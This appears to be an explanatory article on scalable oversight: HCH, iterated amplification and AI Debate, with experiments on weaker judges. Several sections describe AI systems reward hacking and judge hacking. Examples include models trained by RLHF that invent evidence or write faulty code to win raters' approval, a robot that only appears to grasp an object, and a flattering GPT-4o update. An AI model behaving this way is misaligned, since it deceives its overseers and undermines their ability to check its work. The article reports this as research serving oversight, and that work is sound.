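# HCH and Debate: two proposals for supervising AI systems that outperform their supervisors, and how far they can be built now

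## The problem that both proposals address

HCH and Debate are two proposals for supervising an AI system whose work is too hard for its supervisor to check. HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH", is an idealized process in which a person answers a question with help from copies of the same person, each of whom can consult further copies. In Debate, two AI systems argue against each other before a judge, and training rewards the winner.

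Paul Christiano published the definition of HCH in January 2016. In May 2018, *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei) proposed Debate. That October, *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei) described iterated amplification, a training scheme meant to approximate HCH with a machine-learning model. All four researchers did this 2018 work at OpenAI. Both papers start from the problem that a model learns from feedback, and the quality of that feedback is limited by the ability of whoever gives it.

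### How feedback trains a language model

A language model is a program that produces text. Developers first train it to predict the next word across a very large body of writing, which gives it fluency and a good deal of knowledge but no particular aim. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the later stages. Developers fine-tune the model on examples of ideal responses, then apply reinforcement learning. They have the model write responses to a prompt, rate those responses, and adjust the model to make higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. The rating, called the reward, is the model's only evidence in this stage of what a good answer is.

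For some tasks, a short program can compute the reward, for example by applying the rules of Go to decide who won or by checking a sum against an answer key. Most useful tasks have no such program, so developers rely on human judgment. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate only a sample of outputs, because asking them about every output would cost too much. A second model, the reward model, learns to imitate their ratings, and developers then train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model rates highly. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish between whether an output is correct, whether a hurried human rater approves it, and what rating the reward model predicts. Training raises the predicted rating, and developers hope that correctness and human approval rise with it.

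Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces the human rater with a language model, which judges each output and supplies the reward. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, expect the method to spread, since one general judge can replace many hand-built reward functions. They also think it natural for a developer to use last generation's model as the judge that trains the next one, in which case the judge would usually be weaker than the model it trains.

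### A convincing wrong answer

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small language models on school arithmetic problems in this way. The judge saw the problem and the proposed solution, but no answer key. In one problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter, and the task was to find how many they drew altogether. The model being trained correctly worked out that Peter drew 8 and Quincy drew 28, but it added 5 + 8 + 28 and got 31 instead of 41. The judge, a model almost five times as large, gave the solution 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1 and accepted it.

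Anyone who adds the three numbers will find the mistake, but the judge accepted the solution because everything except its last number looks like a correct answer. One such error would do little harm on its own, but reinforcement learning rewards the accepted answer and makes similar answers more likely. In one of Wang's pairings, the share of test answers that the judge accepted rose from 0.57 to 0.91 over 150 training steps, while the share that were correct fell from 0.33 to 0.25. With a weaker judge, acceptance reached 1.00 and accuracy dropped to 0.02. As a control, Wang repeated the training with the answer key as the reward. The larger of the two models then gained about five percentage points. The smaller one showed no clear gain, so the judge alone does not explain why it failed to improve.

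Reward hacking occurs when a system gains reward through errors in the reward signal rather than by doing the task better. It can happen without a judge. Wen and colleagues describe a boat in a video game that circled and hit the same target over and over because hitting targets scored points. Judge hacking is reward hacking that exploits a weakness of the judge, human or machine. In an early example with a human judge, described by OpenAI in 2017, a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

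How large can the gap between approval and truth become? Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, gives a simple account. Let *a* be the share of answers that are correct, *f* the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and *m* the share of correct answers that it rejects. The judge's pass rate *p* then exceeds the true accuracy by

*p* − *a* = (1 − *a*)*f* − *am*,

which can never be more than 1 − *a*. A model that is nearly always right leaves little to exploit, and a model that is usually wrong leaves a great deal. Zhou had one model both write and judge answers to school arithmetic, and kept accuracy low on purpose by suppressing its written reasoning. Training raised the pass rate from 0.72 to 0.94 while accuracy stayed near 0.20, a gap of 0.74 against a ceiling of about 0.79. When the model could reason step by step, its accuracy was high and the gap shrank to roughly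 0.1. So the headline figure comes from a deliberately exposed setting. The formula says where to expect such settings in practice, namely on tasks that the model itself finds hard.

People do better than small models at adding three numbers, but they have the same weakness on longer work. Wen and colleagues asked people to check answers about long stories within three minutes, and computer programs within ten. RLHF barely improved the models' accuracy, but raters approved their work more often. In the set-up whose reward model imitated human ratings of the same task, on story questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, raters accepted 41.0% of the wrong answers before training and 65.1% after. The trained model had learned to invent or cherry-pick supporting evidence. On the programming task, it wrote faulty programs that passed the tests the raters thought to run.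 Raters with more time might have caught more errors, but the time limits are a fair stand-in for the position of an expert who has a week to spend on a problem that needs a year.

A milder case occurred in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. The company withdrew it within days. Its early assessment was that several changes had together caused the problem, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers.

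A better judge helps, but only up to a point. Wang found that judges that were better at telling right from wrong solutions at the start were fooled less by the end. After 100 steps, though, even the best of the main judges accepted about half of all wrong answers. Kenton and colleagues argue that the problem gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model it trains. Wang's results do not settle this. The judge's quality seemed to matter more than its lead over the model, but 12 pairings were too few to separate the two effects, and only one pairing had a judge smaller than the model being trained.

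Zhou found a more effective remedy, making the judge commit to its own answer before using the one under review. The share of wrong answers the judge accepted fell from 0.719 to 0.012. But this remedy compares the model's answer with the judge's, so it needs a judge that can solve the problem. A judge that cannot will reject correct answers along with wrong ones, since neither will match its own.

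### Scalable oversight and the hope behind both proposals

Scalable oversight means methods that let a weaker supervisor give correct feedback on the work of a stronger system. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) explain that "scalable" means the supervision, whether labels, rewards or critiques, has to stay reliable after models reach and pass broadly human-level performance.

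Irving and colleagues sort tasks by what a person can contribute. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling a picture. A person cannot perform others, such as a backflip by an oddly built robot, but can recognize when they are done well. In a third group of tasks, a person can do neither, because the answer may contain a flaw too subtle to notice. Christiano and colleagues call such tasks "beyond human scale" and give the design of a city's transit system as an example. Feedback on how the finished system performs takes about ten years to arrive, so developers tend to reward a short-term stand-in such as user satisfaction, and a model trained hard against a stand-in will learn to exploit it.

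Both proposals rest on the hope that checking a small piece of a problem is easier than solving the whole. A planner who cannot judge between two transit designs may still be able to compare their construction costs once someone has found similar projects and worked out how each design differs from them. In iterated amplification, a person splits the large question into smaller ones, copies of the model answer those, and the person combines the answers. The combined answer then serves as training data for the model. In Debate, nobody lists all the pieces, but each debater attacks what it takes to be the weakest point in the other's case, and the argument narrows to a single point that the judge can decide. In the pictures problem, a person using amplification would ask "what is 5 + 8 + 28?" as a separate question, while in Debate an opponent would point at the last line and say that the sum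 is 41.

Christiano and colleagues see the two schemes as closely related because in both, AI systems help a person with relevant subquestions. The main difference is that in amplification an independent copy of the model with no stake in the outcome answers a subquestion, while in Debate a debater with a position to defend answers it.

The hope could fail differently for each proposal. Amplification works only if a person coordinating several copies of a model does better than one copy working alone, though the improvement can be slight because training repeats the step many times. Debate depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, and Irving and colleagues say that only experiment can show whether this holds in a given setting. The pictures problem is too easy a test of both proposals, because its whole fault is in one line that anyone can check. It gives no reason to think that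 a transit plan or a long scientific argument can be broken into parts that are as easy to check.

### Testing with a judge who is weaker on purpose

Testing whether a method catches errors that no human can recognize seems to require someone who can recognize them. *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) suggests a way around this problem. Researchers choose a task on which a model is better than one group of people and worse than another, so that its ability is "sandwiched" between theirs. They then look for a method by which the less able group can get the model to perform as well as the experts could have made it perform. For example, people who cannot code might supervise a model that writes short programs, or people who speak only French might supervise a model that translates into English. Cotra's list of aids for the less able group includes splitting the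 problem among many people, as in HCH, and having models explain themselves, perhaps through debate.

Bowman and colleagues turned sandwiching into an experimental design. The non-experts work with the model until they are satisfied with its performance. They may use any technique that doesn't involve help from experts or expert writing. The experts examine the result only afterwards, and if it is poor, the researchers revise the technique and start again. The aim is a technique dependable enough that the non-experts succeed at the first attempt and the experts are no longer needed.

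Their own trial relaxed this design by letting participants only chat with the model, not retrain it, and by using an existing answer key in place of the experts. Ten people answered multiple-choice questions, 100 in each condition. Half of them answered specialized exam questions from a collection called MMLU. The other half answered questions about stories of about 5,000 words, from a collection called QuALITY, with five minutes per question. Bowman and colleagues left out one person from each group who did better alone than the model, since such a person is not a weaker supervisor.

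| Percentage of answers correct | Exam questions (MMLU) | Timed reading (QuALITY) |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| Person with model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Four people with model, weighted vote | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People working with the model did better than either the people or the model alone, but still much worse than the experts. The trial was meant to establish that a better technique would have room to improve on this result, and it did. It did not test HCH or Debate.

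A language model can also serve as the weaker supervisor. Kenton and colleagues trained one of Google's Gemini models on mathematics problems with known answers, with a smaller Gemini model as the judge. Except in a comparison run, they used the answers only to measure how often the judge was right, not for training. A model judge is much cheaper than hiring people, and it can make many thousands of judgments, enough for researchers to watch judge hacking develop during training.

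Every experiment of this kind leaves some things untested. The experimenter has to know the answers, so the questions must have definite ones, but much of the work that most needs oversight involves value judgments. Experts and non-experts may disagree about those without either being mistaken, in which case there is no correct answer to score against. Bowman and colleagues add that multiple-choice questions are common on the web, so their model had in effect practised the task, and that their participants saw the correct answer after each question, which no one supervising a superhuman system would. Kenton and colleagues point out that their judge and their model have similar architectures and training data. A person supervising a far more capable system might make different kinds of mistakes from those a small model makes when judging a larger, similar one.

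### What it means to implement HCH or Debate

A team that says it has implemented one of these proposals may mean any of three things, which require quite different evidence.

With prompting, the team instructs existing models to play the roles. One copy splits a question and others answer the parts, or two copies argue and another decides. The models themselves don't change, so the experiment can show whether the procedure helps a judge with current models, but not what models would learn to do if they were rewarded for winning. Bowman and colleagues note that prompting can approximate Debate, but that the full proposal requires a training objective that sets the two sides against each other.

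The team trains the model on a signal that the procedure produces. For HCH, this means iterated amplification or something like it, in which the model learns to give directly the answers that the slow procedure produced. For Debate, it means reinforcement learning on wins and losses. Judge hacking becomes a real risk at this stage, because training rewards the model for finding the judge's weaknesses.

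A developer relies on the result for safety when it acts on judgments that have no answer key and where a confident mistake would be costly. Success on questions with known answers supports doing this but does not establish that it is safe. Bowman and colleagues said their own method was not ready for high-stakes use. When their participants' weighted vote had the highest possible confidence, 99%, the answer was correct 81% of the time on the exam questions and 88% on the stories.

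## HCH: a tree of humans answering questions

Suppose a person called Hugh has a machine that answers questions. Whatever he asks, the machine replies exactly as Hugh would reply if he had the same machine to consult. That is the definition of HCH that Christiano gives in *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), a repost of his 2016 text. If H(*q*; *X*) stands for Hugh's answer to question *q* when he may put sub-questions to *X*, then

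HCH(*q*) = H(*q*; HCH).

HCH appears on both sides of the equation because it is both what Hugh consults and the result of his consulting it. Written out in full, the equation describes a tree with Hugh at the top, copies of him answering his sub-questions, and further copies answering theirs. Christiano called HCH the best way he knew to specify "a human's enlightened judgment", but said it had plenty of problems.

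The equation leaves out time. Rafael Harth, commenting on Christiano's post, noted that HCH is a family of schemes, one for each combination of human and time limit per copy. The time a copy spends waiting for sub-answers must also not count toward its limit. Otherwise the whole tree would have to finish within the time allowed to the person at the top.

The equation also doesn't guarantee that the tree ever ends. If Hugh passes every question on unchanged, so does each copy, and nobody does any work. Another commenter, Vaniver, described a strategy that avoids this. Hugh answers a question himself if he can, splits it into simpler ones if he can't, and reports back when he is stuck. A builder can also impose a depth limit:

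HCH₀(*q*) = H(*q*), and HCHₙ(*q*) = H(*q*; HCHₙ₋₁).

At depth 0 Hugh works alone. At depth *n* he consults copies who have *n* − 1 levels beneath them.

### Checking a thousand pages

Suppose Hugh must find out whether a 1,000-page report on a dam contradicts itself. He gives 100 pages to each of ten copies of himself. Each of those copies gives ten pages to each of ten more, who each divide their ten pages among another ten. The last 1,000 copies read one page each, and Hugh and the 110 copies in between combine the answers, so nobody reads more than one page of the report.

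To hand over 100 pages he hasn't read, Hugh needs a way to refer to text without copying it out. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, by Ought, a non-profit that studied how to put such schemes into practice, uses pointers for this. A pointer is a label for a piece of text, which the recipient can open or pass on unopened.

This plan misses the most likely kind of contradiction. Page 12 gives 1998 as the year the operator replaced the spillway gates, and page 840 describes the gates as original. Each page is consistent on its own, so if the readers report only "no contradiction here", the answer at the top will be a confident but mistaken "no". The readers have to pass up what their pages assert, and the people above them have to decide which assertions to keep. Someone summarizing ten pages may drop the date of a gate replacement as a minor detail.

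Hugh could split the job by pairs of pages instead. There are 499,500 pairs, so with ten-way splits he needs six levels, and someone will compare page 12 with page 840. Finding a contradiction that appears only when three pages are read together would take about 166 million comparisons and nine levels. The definition of HCH allows all of this because it doesn't limit the number of people. A method that needs fewer people is to ask for a list of topics and then collect every claim in the report about each one, but that works only if somebody thinks to list the gates.

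Suppose the person comparing statements about the gates wonders whether page 840 refers to the gates or only their frames. In weak HCH, a copy receives a question, returns an answer, and can't be contacted again, so a follow-up goes to a new copy, who has to reread the page. In strong HCH, copies can message each other directly and use a shared memory, so the person can ask the copy who read the page. Christiano later used "HCH" for the strong version, while many other writers still mean the weak one, so older discussions are easy to misread.

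Ought describes a restrained form of the strong version, in which each message to a copy produces a new copy that remembers the exchange, while the old one stays unchanged and available. Ought proposes this because if one copy's edits could alter work in distant parts of the tree, it would be unclear what counted as a helpful edit. Real people can't be saved and restored, so Ought would have different workers stand in for one copy, relying on written notes.

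Pointers also make the tree universal, meaning that a large enough tree could run any program, because each copy can carry out one step of a Turing machine, a simple formal model that can run any program. But the tree could then run a program that none of the people in it understood.

### Too many solutions

Without a depth limit, the equation can have more than one solution. Suppose Hugh is asked whether a drug works, and he puts the same question to HCH and repeats the reply. Then both "yes" and "no" satisfy the equation.

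Christiano had met this difficulty in an earlier text on Arbital. *Implementing our considered judgment* defines a person's considered judgment as a function *J* that stays the same when the person reconsiders every question with *J*'s help. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one such function exists if its answers may be random, but there may be several. In chess, for example, Hugh can decide whether White wins by asking about each position one move later. The chain of questions ends at checkmates, where the answer is known. But if play can return to an earlier position, the questions form a loop, and Hugh could wrongly give a drawn game any value.

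A commenter on Christiano's post, cousin_it, described a worse possibility, that HCH might return a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer to every question. Christiano replied that HCH has more than one solution when chains of questions need not end. He wrote that somebody has to rule out any bad solutions, and that he wouldn't count on a method finding the right one by itself. In the Arbital text he had called such an answer a virus and thought it unlikely to take over completely, because Hugh can answer some questions directly and would not answer those with a virus. He also hoped that very detailed scrutiny would catch milder cases. If it could not, he would allow only sets of questions in which every chain ends.

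A depth limit has the same effect. HCH₀ is Hugh alone, and each level determines the next. The limit doesn't prevent a persuasive but false answer from misleading the copy of Hugh who asked for it.

### Training a model to stand in for the tree

Even with a limit, nobody would run HCH. Ten levels of people, each asking ten questions and working for a day, come to about 1.1 billion working days, or three million years. HCH is useful as the target for iterated amplification. Separating the target from the training splits the safety question into whether HCH would give good answers, and then whether training gets close enough to HCH to keep what was good about it.

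Cotra set out the training procedure in *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018):

1. Train a model, A₀, to do small tasks as Hugh would do them alone.
2. Amplify: give Hugh many copies of A₀. He splits a larger task among them and combines their results.
3. Distill: train a new model, A₁, to produce directly what Hugh and the copies produced together.
4. Repeat, with copies of A₁ as Hugh's assistants.

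In the notation of *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, a critique of the scheme, Aₙ₊₁ = Distill(Amplify(H, Aₙ)). Hugh himself stays the same throughout.

In the dam report example, A₀ can check one page. Hugh and ten copies of A₀ check ten pages, and A₁ learns to do that unaided. Hugh and ten copies of A₁ check a hundred pages, which A₂ learns to do, and one more round trains A₃ to check a thousand. If distillation lost nothing, A₃ would answer exactly as HCH₃ does. Each training example needs one person and ten calls to a model, instead of 1,111 people. This works only if A₃ can learn to do in one go what took the whole tree, including whatever comparisons made it possible to notice the gates.

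Cotra compares the scheme to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program that learned Go by playing itself. In the amplification step, a search uses the moves suggested by the program's neural network to look further ahead. In the distillation step, the network is trained to predict the moves the search selects.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, doubts the comparison with Go. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), he points out that the rules of Go, which are outside the training loop, determine who won and so keep the program aimed at winning. Iterated amplification has only the judgment of the human and the assistants. If further thought stops improving that judgment, repeating the loop will not improve it either.

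### Imitation and approval

Distillation can take two forms, and the choice affects both safety and ability. In training by imitation, Hugh and his assistants write an answer, and the model learns to reproduce it. In training by approval, the model writes the answer, Hugh and his assistants rate it, and the model learns to get high ratings. Christiano defined both versions and guessed that approval could probably bring out the learning algorithm's full ability, while imitation probably could not. One reason to expect a difference is that imitation requires Hugh's team to produce a good answer, while approval only requires them to recognize one.

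Relying on Hugh's team to recognize good answers also makes judge hacking possible. A model that perfectly imitated the team in every round would reproduce a tree of humans, whereas one that perfectly sought approval would produce a tree in which every human reads messages optimized to please him. Hugh's team is a stronger judge than Hugh alone and gets stronger each round, but the model gets stronger too. One reader of Cotra's account thought imitation was safe and approval was unsafe, and asked for separate names so that people would stop discussing them as one design.

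Imitation is not automatically safe either. Hugh may decide to search a million candidate answers for the best one, and an imitator will learn to do the same. According to Arbital, such a search can turn up an answer that is very persuasive but inaccurate.

### The case for HCH

The argument that HCH would be capable depends on factored cognition, the hypothesis that hard thinking can be split into small pieces done by workers who see only their own piece. In chess, the clearest example, an ordinary player in a large enough tree would play perfectly, since each copy only has to list the moves and ask about the resulting positions. In the Arbital text, Christiano argues that much other thinking can use similar tricks. Finding the best rocket design, for example, reduces to repeatedly deciding which of two designs is better. Hugh can also ask how to approach a question before he starts, or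 what he has overlooked.

Hugh has to be capable enough to use the machine well. A four-year-old with the same machine would have no better views on political economy than without it, and would still play terrible chess. Christiano thinks there is probably a threshold above which a person knows to ask the questions that lead to further progress, and that adults with a few days to think are above it. He admits that if there is no such threshold, the child's failure suggests that adults will also fail, but on harder questions. Even then, he would expect the adults' considered judgment to be much wiser than they are.

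The safety argument is that the tree contains only a person thinking in his usual way and writing messages that other people can read. Yudkowsky accepts an important part of this argument. He agrees that an exact imitation of a decent person would be as decent as the person, unlike a system that learned to maximize that person's approval, and he calls this the central interesting idea in the proposal. Christiano, however, saw a conflict between safety and capability. A more guarded Hugh, who refuses suspicious questions and distrusts clever answers, keeps the system closer to his own judgment but makes it less capable. Christiano considered it an open question whether a prudent person could make the system both safe and capable.

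### Can the work be split, and can short thinkers do it?

Some skills are hard to break into smaller questions. A bilingual person can translate a sentence without being able to list the rules. To translate by explicit reasoning, a tree of such people might first have to work out a lot of linguistics. The model would then have to learn that reasoning, which could be harder than learning to translate from examples. In that case, a developer who trained a model directly on translations would have a working translator sooner. Christiano has accepted this as a general limitation of iterated amplification, in which learning one ability may require first learning a harder one.

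Yudkowsky's test case is Hessian-free optimization, a technique for training neural networks that has no everyday analogy. Workers who arrive knowing only arithmetic can learn algebra, but that uses up the one day each of them has. He cannot see how any number of them would invent the technique unless they were blindly operating a program that understood it for them. Christiano replied that he and Yudkowsky disagree about whether cognitive work can be split, and that the way to settle this is to find simple tasks on which they expect different results and run the experiment.

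This reflects a dispute over whether many people thinking briefly are equivalent to one person thinking for a long time. Supporters of HCH often describe it as what Hugh would conclude after thinking for a very long time. The equivalence is believable for some problems. A house-hunter with unlimited time would visit every neighbourhood in turn, and many copies of the house-hunter could do the same in parallel and pass their verdicts up the tree. Learning is a harder case, because a year of practising calculus changes a person in ways that notes may not convey to a newcomer.

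Cousin_it asked what a tree with ten levels could achieve if each person had a day and could ask ten questions. Christiano guessed that it could do something like go from no calculus to general relativity, at least if the copies could use pointers. He added that it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. Cousin_it objected that a day is too short even to become fluent in calculus, and asked what a typical day inside the tree would look like. Christiano did not answer that question in the thread.

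Some defenders now make a weaker claim, that a large team of non-experts could match one expert. They use the idea of a person thinking for a long time as an aid to intuition. The weaker claim is enough for the safety argument and, unlike the stronger one, can be tested.

### Errors, and a whole that nobody sees

Ought notes that one wrong answer in the middle of a tree can spoil the answers above it if the people who use it are not careful. If each of the 1,111 people checking the dam report makes a serious mistake one time in a thousand, the chance that none of them does is 0.999¹¹¹¹, or about 33%. Having three copies do each job and taking the majority answer raises the chance that every job comes out right to 99.7%.

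That figure holds only if the three copies make their mistakes independently, but three copies of the same man reading the same page under the same instructions will tend to misread it in the same way. The Arbital text suggests running each check by a different method, which should help. Christiano compares the problem to computing with unreliable parts, which works only if a correction step removes more errors than it introduces. His intuition is that a careful tree meets this condition, but he offers no proof.

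Yudkowsky's main objection would apply even if nobody made a mistake. He calls HCH a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment about a man who knows no Chinese but produces fluent Chinese replies by following written rules for handling symbols. The man can't order the dish he likes, because he doesn't know that the conversation is about food. Similarly, a thousand well-meaning workers can't make a large computation serve good ends if none of them knows what it is for. Yudkowsky concludes that the workers' good intentions don't show that the system as a whole is well-intentioned.

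Christiano agreed, and said this had never been his argument. In his replies to Yudkowsky, he argued that a system turns against its users only if something in it is optimizing for the wrong thing. His plan is to start with weak agents that don't do this, combine them without introducing such optimization, and repeat. He conceded that well-meaning agents can still carry out a harmful optimization together, and that this would put the project "back to square one". So the safety argument also depends on factored cognition. If the only way to do a hard task is to run a search that no worker understands, the tree can't be both capable and safe.

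In a post titled "HCH is not just Mechanical Turk", William Saunders, another AI safety researcher, prefers to picture HCH as a safety team that writes and tests a detailed manual for splitting questions, and a person, Bob, who follows it. People tend to picture Bob as a sensible stranger hired to answer questions for a few minutes at a time, as on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. Saunders finds it hard to trust that kind of system as it grows, since a group of Bobs might hand control to some unsafe process without noticing. With a manual, the safety comes from the team's work on the rules, and only partly from Bob's good character. In the extreme case, the team writes down 100 million possible questions with a rule for each, and needs no Bob.

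Wei Dai, a frequent critic of the proposal, answered that this gives up much of the proposal's appeal. People had hoped that a system that learned to reason as humans do would cope with problems its designers had not foreseen, but a manual covers only the problems its authors thought of. Saunders partly agreed, but replied that Bob can still notice a typing error that a table of rules would miss, and that the team can keep adding rules and checks.

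Dai's broader doubt, which no manual would remove, is that human reasoning is unreliable even among specialists. His examples are that almost everyone is overconfident about morality and that most professional decision theorists hold what he considers the wrong theory. He asks how a future historian would explain why HCH was nevertheless a good thing to approximate. The best available reply is Christiano's threshold argument that a person who knows how to look for his own errors will find them, given enough help. But the help comes from more copies of the same person, so HCH will also defend any mistake that Hugh would defend after any amount of reflection. Christiano later said that some newer approaches do not depend on HCH being good.

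### What a builder has to decide

Cotra calls iterated amplification a template with "slots" for the amplify and distill steps, and says that filling them requires abilities nobody yet has. Her readers also disagreed about the loop that joins the two steps. Her outline starts from a random model, which one reader thought was a mistake because random assistants are useless. Another replied that Hugh, the human in the outline, would just ignore them in the first round.

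HCH leaves the choice of human almost entirely open. Christiano asks for someone "suitably prudent and wise", and Cotra for someone above the threshold of generality, but neither gives a way to test a candidate. A team that needs thousands of examples will also have to hire more than one person, and then the tree no longer consists of copies of a single person. OpenAI postponed the problem in its first experiments by using an algorithm in place of the human.

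Workers' instructions and their methods of splitting questions are closely related. Saunders describes a manual but does not supply one. Its contents would matter a great deal, since in the dam report example the obvious split misses the contradiction. Ought offers several formats for a worker's page, such as plain text, an outline or a set of numbered slots, and leaves the content to the worker. Christiano's most detailed design, meta-execution, is no easier for an outsider to follow. In *what does meta execution without indirection look like*, a reader trying to understand the design asks what one of its three listed ingredients is for.

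Ought is more specific about when to stop. Each question comes with a budget of further questions. The worker passes part of it down with every sub-question and gets back whatever the copies answering them don't use. When a real worker has to wait for an answer, stopping the clock gives that person extra time to think, so Ought prefers to bring in a new worker after each wait, even though this loses whatever the old one had in mind but did not write down. The builder has to find out by trial how large the budget should be and how many rounds of training to run.

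The main disagreement in the texts is about how exact the imitation must be. Yudkowsky would be fairly content with a model that behaved just like Christiano with five fewer IQ points. He would be reassured very little by a model that only passed for human in conversation, because it might differ from a human in any way that people can't detect. He also argues that imitating someone exactly is harder than outperforming them. For example, it takes more skill to play Go so much like a particular master that scholars can't tell the difference than to beat him. A model able to imitate people that closely might therefore already be dangerous. Christiano agreed that perfect imitation is not plausible and said that he doesn't rely on it. His approach depends on two further tools: a way for the overseer to see why a model chose its answer, and a way to find the rare inputs on which it would behave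 badly. He described both as hard problems. A team that builds only the amplify and distill steps therefore lacks the tools that were supposed to make inexact imitation safe.

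## Debate: two systems arguing before a judge

In Debate, the person doesn't have to work out how to split up a question, only who won an argument about it. Irving and colleagues define the game in five steps:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner.
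5. The game is zero-sum: one debater's gain is the other's loss, and each tries to maximize its chance of winning.

Their example is the question of where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob until Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them sees no way to change the judge's mind and resigns. If Alice had switched to Hawaii halfway through, she should have lost, because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska. The debate stays short because it follows a single line of argument, whereas a full comparison of the destinations would cover beaches, prices and weather.

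In self-play, the same neural network plays both Alice and Bob, so the two sides improve at the same rate. After training, a developer can stop at step 2 and take the answer, because the purpose of the debates is to reward good answers during training. As in RLHF, a reward model can stand in for the human judge in most debates. Irving and colleagues expect the reward model to need less training data than the debaters because they assume judging a debate is easier than taking part in one.

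### Harder to lie than to refute a lie

The proposal rests on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie. They hope that, if this is true, both debaters will try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every Nash equilibrium, meaning every pair of strategies where neither debater can do better by changing only its own. They also hope that self-play can find such an equilibrium, and that the resulting debaters will be about as capable as systems trained with no safety measures.

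The claim holds only if the opponent can find what is wrong with a lie. This requires debaters of roughly equal strength, which self-play provides. It also requires that the lie not rest on an obfuscated argument, in which neither debater can find the faulty step.

The judge must then recognize the flaw. Irving and colleagues imagine a proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. Alice says that the first mistake is in Lemma 23.8. Bob breaks the lemma into smaller steps until they disagree about one inference: forgetful functors are unique, left adjoints are unique, and the free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, so the free functor is unique. A judge who knows none of these terms can still see that the conclusion follows. Alice can't switch to disputing another step, because she has already said where the first mistake is. Irving and colleagues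 expect this example to leave readers uneasy, and they ask whether people are good at checking sentences full of words they don't understand. People also tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, which would help a debater whose lie the judge finds plausible.

A debater must lose if even one of their points is refuted, or the debate can't narrow to a single line of argument. Judges may resist this rule: if Bob makes a moving point and a weak one, and Alice shows that the weak one was misleading, the judge may still believe the moving one. The rule also fits badly with conclusions that rest on many pieces of weak evidence. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater overstated their confidence in it.

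Even if all this holds, training may not settle on honesty. Two honest debaters might lose the ability to expose lies because they no longer encounter any, and one of them could then start lying again and win for a while.

### What a perfect judge could decide

To work out how much debate could widen the range of problems a judge can decide, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an algorithm, *H*, that never makes mistakes but has limited time, and assume the debaters have unlimited computing power. Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them, then gives an exact answer.

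The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. A judge working alone can decide these. NP contains the problems for which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. The Computational Complexity blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying every group, but if an adviser supplies 300 names, the judge only has to check 44,850 pairs. A judge with one adviser who makes one statement can therefore decide NP. In symbols, the answer to question *q* is yes if ∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*), meaning that some statement *x* makes *H* accept.

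An opponent adds a second quantifier. Alice wins if ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*), meaning that she has a statement *x* that survives every reply *y*. More turns add more quantifiers. Take the formula

∃*x* ∀*y* ∃*z*: (*x* or *y*) and (*y* ≠ *z*),

where each variable is 0 (false) or 1 (true). Alice says that the formula is true and picks *x* = 1. Bob picks *y* = 0, and Alice picks *z* = 1. The judge puts in the three values, finds that both conditions hold, and declares Alice the winner. Had she opened with *x* = 0, Bob would have won with *y* = 0. With three variables the judge could try all eight combinations. With 300 variables there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations, but the judge still checks only the one that the debaters reach.

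When the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the game decides everything in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The proof turns any such computation into a formula of this kind. Suppose Alice claims that a program gets from memory state *A* to memory state *B* in 2ᵏ steps. Write this claim as *R*ₖ(*A*, *B*). It is true exactly when there is a halfway state *M* for which both halves of the run are correct:

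*R*ₖ(*A*, *B*) = ∃*M* ∀(*X*, *Y*) ∈ {(*A*, *M*), (*M*, *B*)}: *R*ₖ₋₁(*X*, *Y*).

Alice names a halfway state *M*, and Bob picks the half he says is false. After *k* rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge checks. If Alice's claim is true, she names the real halfway state each time and Bob never finds a false half. If her claim is false, at least one half is false whatever she names, and Bob picks a false one. A program with *s* bits of memory has only 2ˢ possible memory states, so it either finishes within 2ˢ steps or repeats itself forever, and *s* rounds are enough. Debate with such a judge can't solve problems outside PSPACE, because a computer could find the winner by playing through every possible debate, one at a time, reusing the same memory.

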